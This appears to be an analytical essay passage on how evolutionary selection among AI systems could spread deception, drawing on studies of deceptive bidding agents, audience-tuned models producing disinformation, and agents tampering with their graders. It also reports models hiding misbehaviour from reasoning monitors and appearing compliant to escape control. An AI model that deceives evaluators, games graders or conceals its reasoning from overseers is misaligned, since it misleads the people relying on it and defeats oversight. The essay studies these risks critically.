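A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose program P has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program R and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, P's lineage is twice as large as R's. After two generations they are equal, and after ten P's lineage still has 4 programs while R's has 1,024.

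Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has $Z(s)$ units of descendants after $s$ generations, the exponent is

$$g = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z(s)^{1/s}$$

This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation, which is 1 for P and 2 for R. A descendant cannot have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because its lineage is part of the ancestor's. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is below the root's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however well it does at first. The Huxley-Gödel Machine applies a similar idea over a much shorter period when it scores an agent by its descendants' test results.

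Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is always slightly worse than its parent, people have no alternatives to choose from, and fitness falls in every generation and can approach zero.

To rule this out, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

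To see why, suppose $a$ is a fitness level below that maximum, $f^*$, but close enough to it that $(1-\eta)f^* < a$. Once a program fitter than $a$ appears, its locked copies multiply by more than $a$ in every generation. Programs with a fitness of $a$ or less multiply by at most $a$. Unlocked programs above that level lose at least a fraction $\eta$ of their offspring to the locked group, so those that stay unlocked multiply by at most $(1-\eta)f^*$, which is less than $a$. Both groups grow more slowly than the locked copies, which therefore take over.

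A developer could come close to η-locking by continuing to copy each model's weights file exactly. But this also preserves any misaligned trait in the file, and it leads to a population made up almost entirely of exact copiers, much like the populations in Hintze's experiments that stopped mutating.

The guarantee fails without an upper limit on fitness. A new program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber all earlier programs, yet nearly all of those offspring, apart from the locked copies, may be useless or harmful. Even with a limit, high average fitness does not rule out a catastrophe if a single bad program can cause one. The expected harm may remain enormous even as the share of such programs shrinks towards zero.

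### Usefulness and deception

Harris then considers a fitness that is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the program. Programs pass on the two parts independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both capability and deception rise to their highest reachable values.

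Copying four designs exactly gives the same result. Each design scores 1 or 2 for usefulness and 1 or 2 for deception, and the sum of its scores is the number of copies it leaves per round. Each design starts with a quarter of the population.

| Usefulness | Deception | Copies per round | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 10 rounds if only usefulness counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
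| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5.1% | 49.95% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 89.8% | 49.95% |

The share of the design that is high in both is

$$\frac{4^{10}}{2^{10} + 3^{10} + 3^{10} + 4^{10}} \approx 0.898$$

About 95% of the designs end up highly useful, so an evaluator watching this population would see usefulness improve as expected. But about 95% also end up highly deceptive. If no design could be both highly useful and highly deceptive, the useful honest design and the useless deceptive one would each eventually make up nearly half the population, because this fitness rule rewards them equally.

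When only usefulness counts, nearly every design becomes useful. Half are still deceptive, because selection no longer favours deception but doesn't remove it either. If developers also caught and discarded 10% of the deceptive designs in each round, the deceptive share would fall to about 26% after ten rounds.

### Selection on objective criteria

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. An AI would then gain nothing by charming its evaluators. Harris acknowledges that AI could still exploit flaws in the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

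A program that grades AI can be fooled too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Lo and Zhao, describes a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. If developers had copied the agents with the best grades, they might have spread skill at attacking graders.

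Selecting on an objective criterion can also spread deception if deception is correlated with the selected trait. If the four-design example instead starts with 40% of designs high in both traits, 40% low in both, and 10% in each of the other two groups, selection on usefulness alone raises the deceptive share from 50% to about 80% in ten rounds, because most of the useful designs are also deceptive. Accuracy collapsed under Pilgrim and colleagues' penalty on token use, even though that criterion was objective.

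A fixed test also limits what selection can achieve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. Researchers at Cambridge built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent and the test keeps getting harder. This removes the limit, but it is less secure than a fixed standard because someone now has to check that the evaluator still measures what people want.

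Some things people want from AI, such as tactful advice, have no agreed objective test. Harris's proposal is therefore most useful for tasks like programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer, provided the AI cannot alter the checker. Even there, the developer would need to test separately for deception, since a correct program is weak evidence of whether the AI would lie about something else.

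### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for a political candidate and posting about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose between the messages.

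El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments. They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. An increase of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests with the original.

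| Task and model | Increase in win rate (points) | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
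| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaigns and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. They tested two models for five kinds of harm, and harm increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

The percentages in the paper's abstract look more dramatic than the counts because most of the starting rates are low. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose 188.6%, from 17 false posts to about 49 out of 1,024, which is still a substantial change. Llama's misrepresentation rose 14%, from 23 misleading sales pitches to about 27. In one of the additional misleading pitches, the model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

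The increase in misleading pitches can explain little of Llama's success. They became only 0.3 percentage points more common, so even if every additional one had turned a loss into a win, they would have added only 0.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading pitches, misrepresentation was mainly a by-product of a more persuasive style. Disinformation could account for more of Qwen's gain on social media, but at most about 3 of the 7.5 points.

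Competition may not have caused all of the harm either. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to misrepresent the product, while its sales hardly improved. Fine-tuning a model on its own messages might make it exaggerate more, regardless of which messages the audience prefers. Comparing the results with those of a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices.

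The results also depended on the audience. When the simulated people were described by age, income and similar facts instead of personalities, populism rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

In this experiment, the audience selected messages, and El and Zou trained one model at a time on the winning messages. No population of models competed to leave copies, so in a Price equation for whole models, all the change is in the transmission term. But the experiment shows that training on an audience's choices can produce misaligned variants that are heritable, because copying the trained weights also copies the new behaviour. Selection could then spread these variants if sellers copied the models that sold the most.

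### Agents that rewrite their own bidding strategy

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Each bidder knows its own true costs and limits, but the client sees only what the bidders say. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor who compared each statement with the truth.

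Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own strategy. Each agent did this only once, although the researchers call it evolution.

When the instructions did not mention deception, the agents made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before the rewrite and in 90–98% after it. Their win rates rose much more, from 2–10% to 20–48%. Because the agents were already deceptive at the start, the experiment is weak evidence that competition produces deception, and better evidence that agents can learn to win while continuing to deceive.

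The low starting win rates are hard to interpret. They come from a single-round test in which the client was told to choose one of two bidders, yet the bidders' win rates add up to at most 16%. The paper also reports false claims in 88% of Qwen's sessions but only 52% of its turns, and these figures should be equal when each session has one turn.

In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues also gave some agents guidance on rewriting their strategies. When the guidance favoured honesty, Gemini won every session. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents without guidance, so this was a poor test of honest bidding. When the agents used their new strategies in nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won 67% of the contracts after guidance towards honesty and 100% after guidance towards deception.

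The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Ying and colleagues had no population in which to test this, since losing agents did not disappear and winning agents were not copied. Pilgrim and colleagues also distinguish rewriting within an agent from selection across a population. However, the new strategies are text, so a company could copy a successful one into other agents, even if it involved deception.

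A proper test would start with equal numbers of honest and deceptive strategies and copy successful bidders more often, with random copying as a control. It should also let some clients discover false claims and refuse to hire the bidder again. Lying carried no penalty in the original experiment because the client never found out whether the winner could finish the job, as real clients usually do.

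### Danger without selfishness

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao state their claim in the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Several cases above support this claim if selfishness means pursuing one's own interests. The cheap, inaccurate agents that took over Pilgrim and colleagues' market, for example, could not have been trying to gain anything.

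Competition for resources is another reason. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that people and AI depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some that people need. It could do this without being hostile or especially intelligent. If a program used a thousandth of the world's computer chips and doubled its use every month, it would need all of them within ten months.

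Hendrycks could accept both cases, since selfishness in his sense requires no intention. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using "selfishness" to mean both a motive and an effect on copying.

A harmful trait may also spread without helping the model get copied. If a popular base model occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, its derivatives can inherit the fault because developers want the model's other qualities. The fault is not selfish even in Hendrycks's sense. Tests for power-seeking or self-protection would miss it, so developers also need to test for ordinary faults in whatever people copy most.

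### When people restore the systems that help them

Selection could also favour AI that benefits people. Lo and Zhao published a model of this in November 2026. In the model, an aligned instance uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed instance uses all of them to copy itself. Each AI lineage inherits a probability that its instances will be aligned.

Helping people gives an aligned lineage an advantage only if it receives some reward that its rivals don't. If AI makes people richer and they buy more chips, self-directed lineages can benefit as much as the aligned ones that did the work.

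In the model, that reward comes after a failure. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop all of them at once. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped them, alignment makes the lineage more likely to recover.

Suppose that in a normal generation each self-directed instance leaves three copies and each aligned instance leaves two. In one generation out of five, a fault stops the whole lineage, and people restore only the aligned instances. If a fraction $f$ of the instances are aligned, the lineage multiplies by $3 - f$ in a normal generation and by $f$ in a bad one. The logarithm of its long-run growth factor is

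$$0.8 \ln(3 - f) + 0.2 \ln f$$

This is highest at $f = 0.6$, where the lineage multiplies by about 1.82 per generation on average. A fully aligned lineage would multiply by 1.74, and a fully self-directed one would die out at the first shared fault. Selection therefore favours a mixture, even though aligned instances leave fewer copies in every normal generation.

The benefit depends on people restoring the right instances. In this example, the best value of $f$ falls to zero if people also restore more than three sevenths of the self-directed instances, or if that many can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find both kinds of threshold in their model, where selection favours no alignment if people target their help too inaccurately or if AI can recover too easily without them.

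Either condition may weaken over time. AI lineages can benefit from putting resources into their own recovery, and as the AI population grows, there can be too little human help for each instance. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits whether or not they check. They may restore a system that harms them if they are attached to it, as many users were to GPT-4o.

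Selection may also favour some alignment, but less than people need to survive. In the model, this danger is greatest when AI can grow without human help. If AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population also weakens AI, so AI cannot drive people to extinction.

In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties for self-directed behaviour favour real compliance only within a certain range. If the penalties are too weak, self-directed AI still does better than compliant AI. If they are too strong, AI that merely appears compliant or escapes control does better than both. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the AI models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Lo and Zhao's model also predicts that alignment produced by restrictions will erode after the restrictions end, unless people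 keep rewarding it in some other way.

The insurance mechanism probably has little effect on today's AI. An operator whose data centre fails normally restarts whatever customers are paying for, without checking how each instance behaved. People have more influence over which traits spread when they decide which models to keep offering.

### Do buyers and developers select for safety?

Human Progress argues that current selection mostly favours unselfish traits, because consumers want safe and accurate AI and companies hurry to fix chatbots that encourage suicide or tell people to leave their spouses. This argument about incentives fits the domestication reply Boudry makes in Quillette, but testing it would require data on how many customers leave after a safety failure, or how much more they pay for a safer model.

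Some evidence supports the argument. Pilgrim and colleagues showed, by fining wrong answers, that a market can select for a trait people want if bad behaviour reliably costs money. Developers also block some harmful variants before anyone can copy them. For example, OpenAI's safety checks rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election content. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

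Their test with real people suggests the opposite. Participants compared product descriptions by the original Llama model and the version trained with text feedback, which misrepresented products slightly more often. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Misrepresentation itself probably didn't drive their choices, since few of the descriptions contained any and participants had no product to check them against.

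Buyers can select against a trait only if they notice it, and they have a reason to do so only if it harms them. A chatbot's offensive replies meet both conditions, so its developer is likely to hear about them quickly. A sales agent's tendency to invent product features may meet neither, because the company that buys the agent gains the sales while its customers bear the harm. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, so the company has a reason to care only if it expects someone to detect the deception.

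A developer could still select for honesty in this case by discarding misleading pitches before training. These pitches seem to explain so little of Llama's gain in sales that the model would probably keep most of the improvement. El and Zou suggest a related approach, using tests during training to detect and suppress harmful behaviour, although they warn that no set of tests will catch everything. It would be harder to persuade a company to do this with Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation may account for more of the gain and readers rarely check the facts.
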